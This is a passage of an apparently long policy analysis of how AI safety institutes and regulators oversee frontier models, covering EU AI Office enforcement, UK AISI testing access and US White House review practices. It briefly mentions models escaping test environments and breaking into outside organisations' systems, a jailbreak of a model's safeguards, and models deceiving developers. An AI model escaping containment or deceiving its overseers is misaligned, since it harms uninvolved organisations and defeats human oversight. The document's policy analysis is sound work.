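In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviewed standards meaningfully before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. In an earlier letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman had called harmonised standards "part of EU law". Finished harmonised standards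 must be open to the public, but the courts have not settled whether the minutes of the committees that draft them must be too. The Commission says they need not be, because drafts have no legal effect. That is a poor reason for secrecy, because the committee makes its choices before a standard takes legal effect.

A better defense of standards is that legislators can set the threshold and leave only the measurement to experts. The American limit on silica dust works roughly this way. The regulator set the limit under a statute, and its rule lists the laboratory methods that employers may use to check compliance. Several of those methods come from NIOSH, the research agency. Employers and workers can dispute the limit with the regulator, which is accountable for it.

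The division is less clear for AI because how a model is tested can determine whether it passes. Suppose a legislature forbids the release of any model that can break into a specified network in more than 5% of attempts. One company's model succeeds in 2% of attempts with ordinary software tools but 12% with better ones. The committee that decides which tools testers may use would decide whether the company can release the model. Legislators would have to set at least the principle for testing, for instance that testers should imitate a skilled and patient attacker.

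Legislators may also leave a numerical threshold to others because they cannot agree on one or expect it to become outdated. The AI Act does set one for general-purpose models, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. These operations are comparatively easy to count, but better training methods make the count a less reliable guide to a model's abilities every year.

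### Is the science ready?

In a 2024 plan that Fort summarises, NIST judged that terminology, shared testing practices and incident response plans were urgent and ready to standardise. It thought that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, needed more basic research first. But agreeing on how to test is much easier than agreeing on what result is safe. Fort found that standards bodies had done less work on measurement and performance than on terminology and management.

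A national institute could easily afford enough test runs to limit the role of chance, so chance is not the main obstacle to a performance threshold. To show with 95% confidence that a model breaks into a network in fewer than 5% of attempts, testers would need to see it fail 59 independent attempts in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy test network, 59 runs would cost about $10,000.

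It is harder to know what the 59 failures mean outside that one test. For many other dangers, such as a model deceiving its developer, researchers have no agreed test. Certifying a model as safe because it met a threshold would therefore claim more than the science can support.

A threshold that triggered extra duties would be easier to defend, because a successful attack is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. A law could require tighter access controls for any model that took over a well-defended network without human help, and treat a failed attack as only one piece of evidence. The test would need replacing far more often than every five years, ISO's usual interval. A legislature could therefore write the trigger into law in general terms and let a national institute update the test every few months. By choosing the test, the institute would help decide which companies faced extra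 duties, so its work would no longer be purely advisory.

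## What makes a body a regulator

An institute that chose such a test would influence companies' legal duties, but it would not be a regulator, because a regulator has legal powers of its own over the companies it oversees. Legislators would have written the duties, and some other body would have to enforce them.

### The powers

The company in the cyberattack example wants to release a model that helps people of ordinary skill break into networks. A regulator could respond in up to six ways, depending on its powers:

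- make a binding rule, for example that developers must test for this ability before every release
- demand information, such as the company's own test results
- inspect, by testing the model or reading the company's logs
- approve or refuse the release
- order the company to repair the safeguard or withdraw the model
- punish the company, usually with a fine, for breaking a rule or an order

Many regulators lack some of these powers. The American nuclear regulator licenses reactors before they operate, but a factory can open without permission from OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. OSHA still regulates factories because it sets limits, inspects workplaces and fines employers. A regulator must be able to find out whether companies follow binding rules and impose consequences if they do not. It does not have to write the rules, since a legislature can do that, or approve products before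 release.

UK AISI's tests look like inspection, but the institute cannot order a company that refuses one to hand over the model.

### The duties

A mistaken order can ruin a company that did nothing wrong, so legal systems attach duties to these powers. A regulator must identify the law that authorises its order and give reasons that the company and a court can check. It normally has to hear the company's side before deciding, and the company can appeal afterwards. The regulator also answers to a legislature, which can question its head, cut its budget or change its powers.

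Courts enforce these duties, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down OSHA's benzene limit. Meeting them also takes time, which is partly why OSHA's silica rule took decades.

An institute has lighter duties than a regulator because its reports do not forbid anything. UK AISI did not need to give OpenAI a formal hearing before publishing the Zero Energy results. A wrong report does not take a product off the market, but it can damage a company's reputation, so a careful institute lets the developer check the facts.

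### How the EU AI Office can act against a developer

The EU AI Office has most of these powers and all of these duties. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and it alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Many of the powers formally belong to the Commission, but the office does the enforcement work.

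Every developer of a general-purpose model must document certain information, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models that may pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of the Commission's press release. These obligations also cover foreign companies that place a model on the EU market. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

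Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers: requesting information, testing a model and ordering changes to it. Before using any of them, the office may start a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation in which the developer can explain itself.

A request for information can cover the documents a developer must keep and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

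The office can test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this if the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts. A serious enough risk can therefore justify a test straight away, without following the steps in order.

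*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, from July 2026, makes the office's access very broad by allowing the European Commission to ask for a model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. UK AISI would have to negotiate for each of these.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) supported this rule because a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. But the rule also prevents the developer from using its own logs to check how the office got its result.

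If the Commission hires outside experts to run the tests, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence, but because developers are the main customers for such tests, it could exclude some of the most experienced people.

The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation gave rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Under Article 93 it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses risks a fine. If the developer offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

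Under the article, the Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern before it can demand a repair to reduce a systemic risk. Oddly, a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A company facing a recall would surely argue in court that the harsher measure needs at least as much evidence.

### Fines and the right to reply

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for turnovers above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. A company with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million, three quarters of its annual revenue, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

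The Commission can impose a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is the same for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model and ignoring a request for changes. If the maximum for refusing access were small, a company with something serious to hide could pay the fine to avoid an inspection. The Commission must also consider any commitments the developer made under a code of practice, so signing the code may reduce a later fine.

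Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and may see the documents behind the findings. Outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted versions, but the company cannot, to protect other firms' secrets. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine, reduce it or increase it. The Commission generally has five years from the offence to impose a fine, though each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

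A five-year investigation would be too slow to deal with a dangerous model released next week. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission needs only a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence looks convincing before the company has answered it.

This is the closest the system comes to refusing approval, but a developer can still release a model without asking permission, and the Commission has to find a reason to stop it. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to show that the release was acceptable, and a slow or understaffed regulator would delay every model instead of missing some.

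### What the 2026 amendment changed

The original act focused the AI Office's powers on models. The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also put the office in charge of finished AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and of those built into very large online platforms or search engines. An assistant that a company builds on its own model would fall under the office, but a hiring tool that a separate vendor builds on that model would normally fall under a national authority.

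For these systems, new Articles 75a to 75d let the office request information, run evaluations, require remedies and impose fines. They also let it charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day that a breach continues. This gives even a rich company, which might decide to pay a one-off fine, a reason to stop. At the maximum rate, the penalty would reach 3% of annual turnover after 219 days (0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.05).

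The office gained this work without a matching increase in staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 people worked on AI safety there before enforcement began. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission then added 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 worked on safety, the total would be 78, fewer than the technical staff of UK AISI, which has no enforcement role.

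### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers in the EU, had found the office's approach "very cooperative" until then.

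The office soon faced a harder case in the July hacking incidents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but said that requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people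 use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Known enforcement so far consists of questions and public warnings, with no reported fine or recall. Even so, the exchange over documents shows what legal powers add, because an institute could have complained about inadequate voluntary answers, but the company would have had no duty to improve them.

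### The exemption for research

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence. The AI Act, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. It also exempts models made and used solely for scientific research. Lawyers cited by Constantin say the exemption puts testing outside the office's powers.

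EU legislators wrote the exemption to protect scientific freedom and innovation. It makes sense for most research, since a university should not need a compliance department to try out a new training method. But the July incidents happened during tests, and the models entered the systems of organisations that had no connection with the research.

The Commission could reply, for example, that the exemption covers testing "prior to" release, so a company can hardly use it for later tests of a model it already sells. This reply would not help with OpenAI's research prototype, which the company never meant to release.

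The Commission could also rely on the duties a developer has for models it sells. The code of practice requires signatories to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. A careless test of an unreleased model might therefore breach the rules, at least once the model is on the market. But the office could object only after the release, when any harm to outsiders might be months old.

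The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. An accidental escape in which a model breaks into a real company does not fit this definition well, even though the model has acted in the real world.

A company that deploys a model internally, for its own work, is doing more than research on it. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the act applies to internal deployment unless the company built and used the model solely for scientific research. One reason is that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". Pistillo, who works for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, acknowledges that whether the act applies is still an open question.

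The words "in the Union" are a serious problem for this argument because the largest American developers do much of their work in the United States. The definition also refers to AI systems, not the models inside them. Pistillo offers other arguments, including one based on a provision that covers systems whose output people use in the EU, but no court has settled the question.

If the companies' reading is right, the act does not cover a model that a developer trains in California, uses there to design its successors and never sells. UK AISI's directors had this kind of use in mind when they warned the prime minister about recursive self-improvement. The AI Office might still learn something about such use, because signatories to the code of practice are asked to describe how they plan to use AI to develop their models further over the next six months, but this information would not give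 the office the power to stop a dangerous use.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Two American states have passed laws that cover how AI companies use their own models internally, but these laws give officials far weaker powers. California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from this internal use, and New York's RAISE Act closely follows it. Both laws rely on disclosure and incident reports, and neither requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

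| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
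| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version dropped the ban.

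Suppose the company in the cyberattack example is large enough for California's full rules to apply. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, and it must publish a report on the model by the time of release. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it can release the model if its framework permits, whatever a state official thinks of the test results.

These laws still count as regulation because they contain binding duties and the state attorney general can sue over a breach. But California divides a regulator's work between its emergency office, which receives incident reports, and the attorney general, who seeks penalties. Neither has a team that tests frontier models, so the state would usually have to learn of a false report from a whistleblower, whom SB 53 protects, or from someone outside the company.

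The penalties are also small for these companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year. The EU maximum for the same developer would be about 1,500 times as large. Penalties for several violations could add up, and no company wants a public lawsuit over safety. Still, the state penalty might not deter a developer under pressure to beat a competitor.

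Because the state laws give no power to block a model, they are hard to misuse, and a state cannot block a safe model by mistake. They are also cheap to run, since a state needs few AI experts to check whether a company has published a document. The approach works best if outsiders read the disclosures and can recognise bad ones.

### Testing and enforcing in one office

The EU, by contrast, has given one office the power to test models and act on the results. The AI Act therefore shows that the two roles can legally be combined, contrary to one argument against turning an institute into a regulator. The practical objection remains open because the office has not yet published an evaluation that led to an order or a fine.

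Combining testing and regulation in one body has a clear advantage when a test finds a weakness. If the AI Office used a new model to break into a network in a test, the people who ran the test could explain the weakness directly to the colleagues drafting the order, and could also test the repair. A separate regulator would first have to check that the institute's test was sound, and might need to repeat it.

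The drawback is that every test becomes potential evidence against the developer, so its lawyers will want to read anything its engineers tell an investigator. The rule on switching off logs already reflects some distrust between the office and the companies. Structured dialogue and binding commitments may preserve some cooperation, although the developer knows throughout that the office can fine it.

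The Commission can also face a conflict between safety and industry promotion, because it enforces the AI Act while investing in European AI. The AI Office's new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, will support work on innovation and adoption as well as model testing. The conflict may be mild for now, since most of the largest developers are American or Chinese. Having to recall a successful European model would be a stronger test of the office's independence.

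Testers who can also give orders need to be more careful about errors. Suppose two of the 20 models due for release are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones, so half of its warnings will be false.

That result is useful to an institute because it narrows 20 models to about four that deserve a closer look. A regulator that blocked every flagged model would keep one safe product off the market for each dangerous one. That might be justified if the danger were a new pandemic, but it would be hard to justify if the danger were a few more scam emails. A hearing gives the developer a chance to show that a flag is a false alarm, provided the regulator can hold the model back in the meantime.

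The EU's office shows that one body can belong in both columns of this comparison:

| | Research institute | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers lend models by agreement and can refuse | Can order access and punish a refusal |
| Publication | Can publish quickly if ministers and its agreements with developers allow it | Must give reasons for its decisions but protect confidential evidence, often until a case ends |
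| Remedies | Advice, warnings and publicity | Orders to repair or withdraw a model, and fines |
| Accountability | Mainly to the ministers who fund it | To courts for individual decisions and to a legislature for its overall record |
| Staffing | Mostly scientists and engineers | Also needs lawyers and investigators, along with its own testers or reliable access to someone else's |
| Error | A false alarm harms a company's reputation, and a missed danger gives false comfort | A false alarm can keep a safe model off the market, and a missed danger can reach the public despite the law |

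## When cooperation is voluntary and when it is not

A research institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The developer may agree because it wants the institute's help or because it fears what the government will do if it refuses. Officials call the cooperation "voluntary" in both cases, so the word alone doesn't show why the developer agreed.

Cooperation is voluntary if the company can refuse without penalty and the tester can respond only by asking again.

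A penalty is something a public authority does to the company because it refused, such as fining it, cancelling a contract or blocking a product. Losing the institute's advice does not count, since the company has only turned down a benefit. Bad publicity is a borderline case, because a company may lose some customers if the institute truthfully reports its refusal, but it can still refuse.

Even if an institute has no powers of its own, another part of government may penalize a company that refuses to cooperate with it. Suppose the company in the cyberattack example will not lend the institute its model. If the institute tells another department, and that department stops the company from selling abroad, the company has been penalized for refusing. Whether cooperation is voluntary therefore depends on how the whole government, and sometimes more than one government, would respond to a refusal.

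### Access to models in Britain

UK AISI's tests are voluntary because it cannot require companies to give it access to their models, and the British government does not penalise those that refuse. Leading developers made a non-binding agreement to government testing around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, but in April 2024 Politico reported that several of them had still not let the institute test new models before release.

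Access later improved a good deal. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), UK AISI was one of several organisations that, together with Anthropic's staff, spent thousands of hours trying to bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

The arrangement faltered in September 2026. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only, and for the first time left the institute out of its pre-release testing. In the same week, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026).

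Mythos 5.1 was designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, two of the fields the institute worries about most. The Cabinet Office nevertheless said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The institute will need access to Anthropic's next model, so it has good reason to avoid criticising this one.

### The White House request of September 2026

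On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

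The policy had not always kept the British out. The institute had worked on Fable 5 before its launch and tested Astra in the week of its release. American testers may have gone first both times. That would make the official's statement true, but it would not explain why the White House now needed to make a request.

The companies' response is only partly clear. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test the new models. Neither company would comment on the request, but Politico's reporters thought Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it so far.

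Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos 5.1 are harder to interpret because they came more than three weeks before the request became public. The company said that only American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others. It may have chosen to limit access itself, or officials may already have made clear what they wanted. The institute had no right to an explanation in either case.

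On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again share models with the institute before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain. In November the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra and examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before their release, so both companies were cooperating again.

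A 17-day pause is short for a diplomatic dispute, but it can easily cover the whole period in which a pre-deployment test could still influence a launch. The institute's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took four days.

The dispute also makes it harder to judge whether cooperation is voluntary. The British government would not have punished either company for refusing the institute, but the companies had reason to worry about what the US government would do if they agreed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, had already argued that American export controls showed how much control the US government could exert over any AI company. A British institute that depends on consent therefore also needs the consent of American officials, at least while the leading developers are American.

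### The terms of Executive Order 14409

The American system also began with the word "voluntary". President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals largely with protecting computer systems against attack. Section 3 covers new AI models and gave officials 60 days to design a review with these steps:

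1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides this after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The terms must protect the company's secrets.
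3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to take part. The final clause of Section 3 also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

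Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model. Press reports often described it as a review before public release, but the paper notes that the order sets no date by which everyone else must have the model. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner. A developer and the government could in principle limit a model to a small group indefinitely.

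The order gives the US centre no role by name. The lead officials must consult several bodies, including NIST, the centre's parent agency, while the NSA decides which models are covered. The government already had voluntary testing agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that it had added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The order thus moved much of the responsibility for new models towards agencies that work in secret.

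A voluntary review can miss the models it was meant to catch. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the review could have gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. But over the previous month, developers had learned that the government could also act outside the review.

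### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The directive would also have covered most of the staff at UK AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

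The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government has not published its account, so outsiders have only the company's description of the evidence.

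A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department did not make the letter's legal basis public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* gives the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that act, the department can privately inform a company that it needs an export licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

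Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but an order covering every foreigner was new. If Just Security is right about the statute, the government did impose a licence requirement on two AI models, although formally it applied only to exports. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not promptly separate them from foreign users.

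The shutdown lasted nineteen days, until 1 July. Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

When OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, the White House asked it to limit the release to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. A source told Gold that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI released the model as a limited preview on 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic.

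OpenAI made clear that the limited preview was not its idea. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had been planning a launch open to everyone. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.

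The review that the June order called for played no part in this, because it did not exist yet. OpenAI's executives said so at a briefing on the day of the preview, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Officials got one model withdrawn and another held back before there was any system for a company to join or decline. This timing does not seem to quite fit the claim in Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used its "voluntary" system to shape the release of two powerful models within weeks.

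### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the framework at the start of August. On 4 August, White House staff went over it with invited companies, and the administration planned to keep it private, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Uninvited companies did not know what the framework contained.

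According to leaked details in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review applies only to "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Leaving out open models is odd if the purpose is to prevent irreversible harm, since nobody can recall an open model after its release. The choice may simply reflect that the most capable American models are closed.

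The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions about it that the public could not answer, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Knowing the latter would have helped explain the September dispute with Britain.

Semafor took a more relaxed view of the secrecy, suggesting that the government had very little to hide yet. Testing methods are immature, and a detailed benchmark could help someone train a model to pass it. But immature methods are a weak reason to conceal the rest of the review process. Officials could publish who decides, how long a review may last and how a company can object without revealing any test questions.

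Secrecy also makes it harder to test whether cooperation is voluntary. A company outside the process cannot know what it would be agreeing to, or what officials would do if it declined. Even a participating company may not know whether officials treat its competitors the same way.

### The case that this is a de facto licence

A de facto licence is a practice that works like a permission requirement although no law calls it one. Critics on the left and the right have used the term for the American system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* comes from a progressive think tank. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, had reached a similar view by June. Their case comes down to the following steps:

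1. The government can badly hurt a developer whose release it dislikes.
2. Developers know this and allow for it when officials ask for something.
3. They therefore restrict a model when officials ask, and release it widely once officials agree.
4. Officials do this often enough that a developer has to expect it with every new frontier model.
5. Permission that a developer needs in practice is a licence, whatever the government calls it.

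The June directive is strong evidence that the government can hurt an AI company, since it shut down a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker evidence that the government punishes companies for refusing its requests. The Center for American Progress writes of an administration "punishing companies for not complying with its requests", but nothing public shows that Anthropic had refused a request about these models. Anthropic says it worked with the US government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

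The directive may also have been more about the company than the models. Anthropic and the administration had been in a legal fight since February, when the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were not very frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. If so, other developers might conclude that they should avoid quarrels with the administration. That pressure would be broader than a duty to submit models for review, and in some ways worse.

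An unstated threat can change behaviour even if it seems unlikely to be carried out. Suppose a company would lose $100 million by delaying a launch for two weeks and $2 billion if it were shut down. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that refusing the delay will lead to a shutdown, its expected loss from refusing is $200 million, so it accepts the delay. This invented example shows why one dramatic use of a power can make many later requests effective.

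OpenAI's conduct fits this reasoning, though not perfectly. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Fear of the same treatment cannot explain that earlier cooperation, but it could explain why OpenAI gave up its planned open launch. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request.

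The evidence that this has become routine is mixed. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports, citing CNBC's sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of early partners. The official who spoke of a policy for "every new frontier model" also described a regular practice. But there is no public case of officials refusing a model outright, and the known restrictions lasted about two or three weeks. The framework does not seem to cover developers of open models at all.

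Whether the American practice counts as a licence depends partly on how one defines the term. An ordinary licensing law has published criteria, and a company that fails to meet them can ask for reasons and appeal. As far as outsiders can see, the American practice has none of these features. Transformer called it "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", which is partly fair, because the government acted against Fable 5 only after its public release. These defects make it a bad licensing system, but they don't make developers any freer to refuse.

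### The administration's denial

The administration rejects the description. An official cited the June order and told reporters that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. The law firm HSF Kramer also noted in *License to model* (2026) that the administration had stressed that the framework was voluntary and aimed to balance American leadership in AI against security.

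The denial has a reasonable legal basis. The order's disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises, and another section preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore use export controls without breaching the order, although the Center for American Progress calls the June directive a "stark contradiction" of it. The disclaimer gives developers little protection, since the government can leave section 3 voluntary and apply pressure through a different law.

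Supporters also say that the order formalised what companies were already doing. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, points to OpenAI's programme that gives trusted security defenders early access to its models. Anthropic had a similar programme for Mythos. The institute thinks a common procedure will make such releases more orderly and help the government protect infrastructure. Holding back a dangerous model for a few weeks while defenders repair their systems is a sensible precaution, and a company might well choose it freely.

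Large developers may like the arrangement. Just Security's essay on the order argues that they stand to gain official approval and influence over who counts as a trusted partner, while smaller competitors are left out. On this view, the system can control the market with the full consent of the participating companies. Rivals without early access never consented, and the test of voluntariness would miss this if it covered only developers.

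The denial is convincing about the text of the order but much less so about events in June and July. "De facto licence" is a fair description of how Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were treated in those weeks, because officials determined when most customers could use them. It is less certain that the term fits the system since August, for which the evidence is mainly anonymous statements and a document that the public cannot read. The administration could easily strengthen its case by publishing the framework and promising that declining a review would have no consequences.

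### What consent is good for

Genuine consent is still a reasonable basis for testing, partly because it is fast. UK AISI can begin as soon as a company gives it access, whereas the EU AI Office must complete formal steps before it can demand information or test a model. Those steps would give a company many more chances to slow the office down.

Another advantage of voluntary cooperation is candour. If an engineer tells a tester where a safeguard is weak, the tester can spend four days testing that weak point instead of looking for it. However, nobody has measured how much companies hold back from regulators compared with institutes. Voluntary candour also has limits, as the EU office found after the July hacking incidents.

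Friendly relations with developers also help an institute recruit staff. Most people who can test a frontier model can also build one. An engineer may accept a lower salary at an institute for two years if a company will gladly rehire them afterwards. A company might also lend specialists to an institute, but it would be very unlikely to lend them to a body that was investigating it. But a tester who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it. An institute can limit this risk by not assigning people to test models from their recent or likely future employers, though a small institute may have few others to assign.

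### How consent fails

When cooperation is voluntary, a developer is most likely to refuse a test when it matters most. A company with a safe model and plenty of time has little to lose by lending it to an institute, but it has more to lose if the model has an embarrassing weakness or a competitor will launch next week. The models an institute never sees may therefore be worse than the ones it tests, and it cannot tell how much worse from its own results.

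When cooperation is voluntary, an institute's comparisons can be incomplete even if each developer usually agrees. Suppose it wants to compare the newest models of five developers, and each agrees 90% of the time. If their decisions are independent, all five will agree about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so at least one model will be missing from roughly two in five comparisons.

In practice the decisions are not independent. The White House request affected two leading developers at once, and a broader request could have covered every American company. Good relations can overcome a company's reluctance, but not an instruction from its own government. After a broader request, even a British institute with excellent relations with all the American companies might have been left with only the models from Google DeepMind's London researchers, if those did not count as American too.

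An institute that depends on developers' consent can also become reluctant to criticize them. If it publishes a harsh report, the developer may not lend it the next model, and the institute cannot compel it to. There is no public sign that UK AISI has softened a finding for this reason, and its report on the OpenAI models that broke into its hardest test network was unflattering. But outsiders would struggle to detect a softened finding, so the lack of a known case is only modest reassurance.

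### Private evaluators inside the companies

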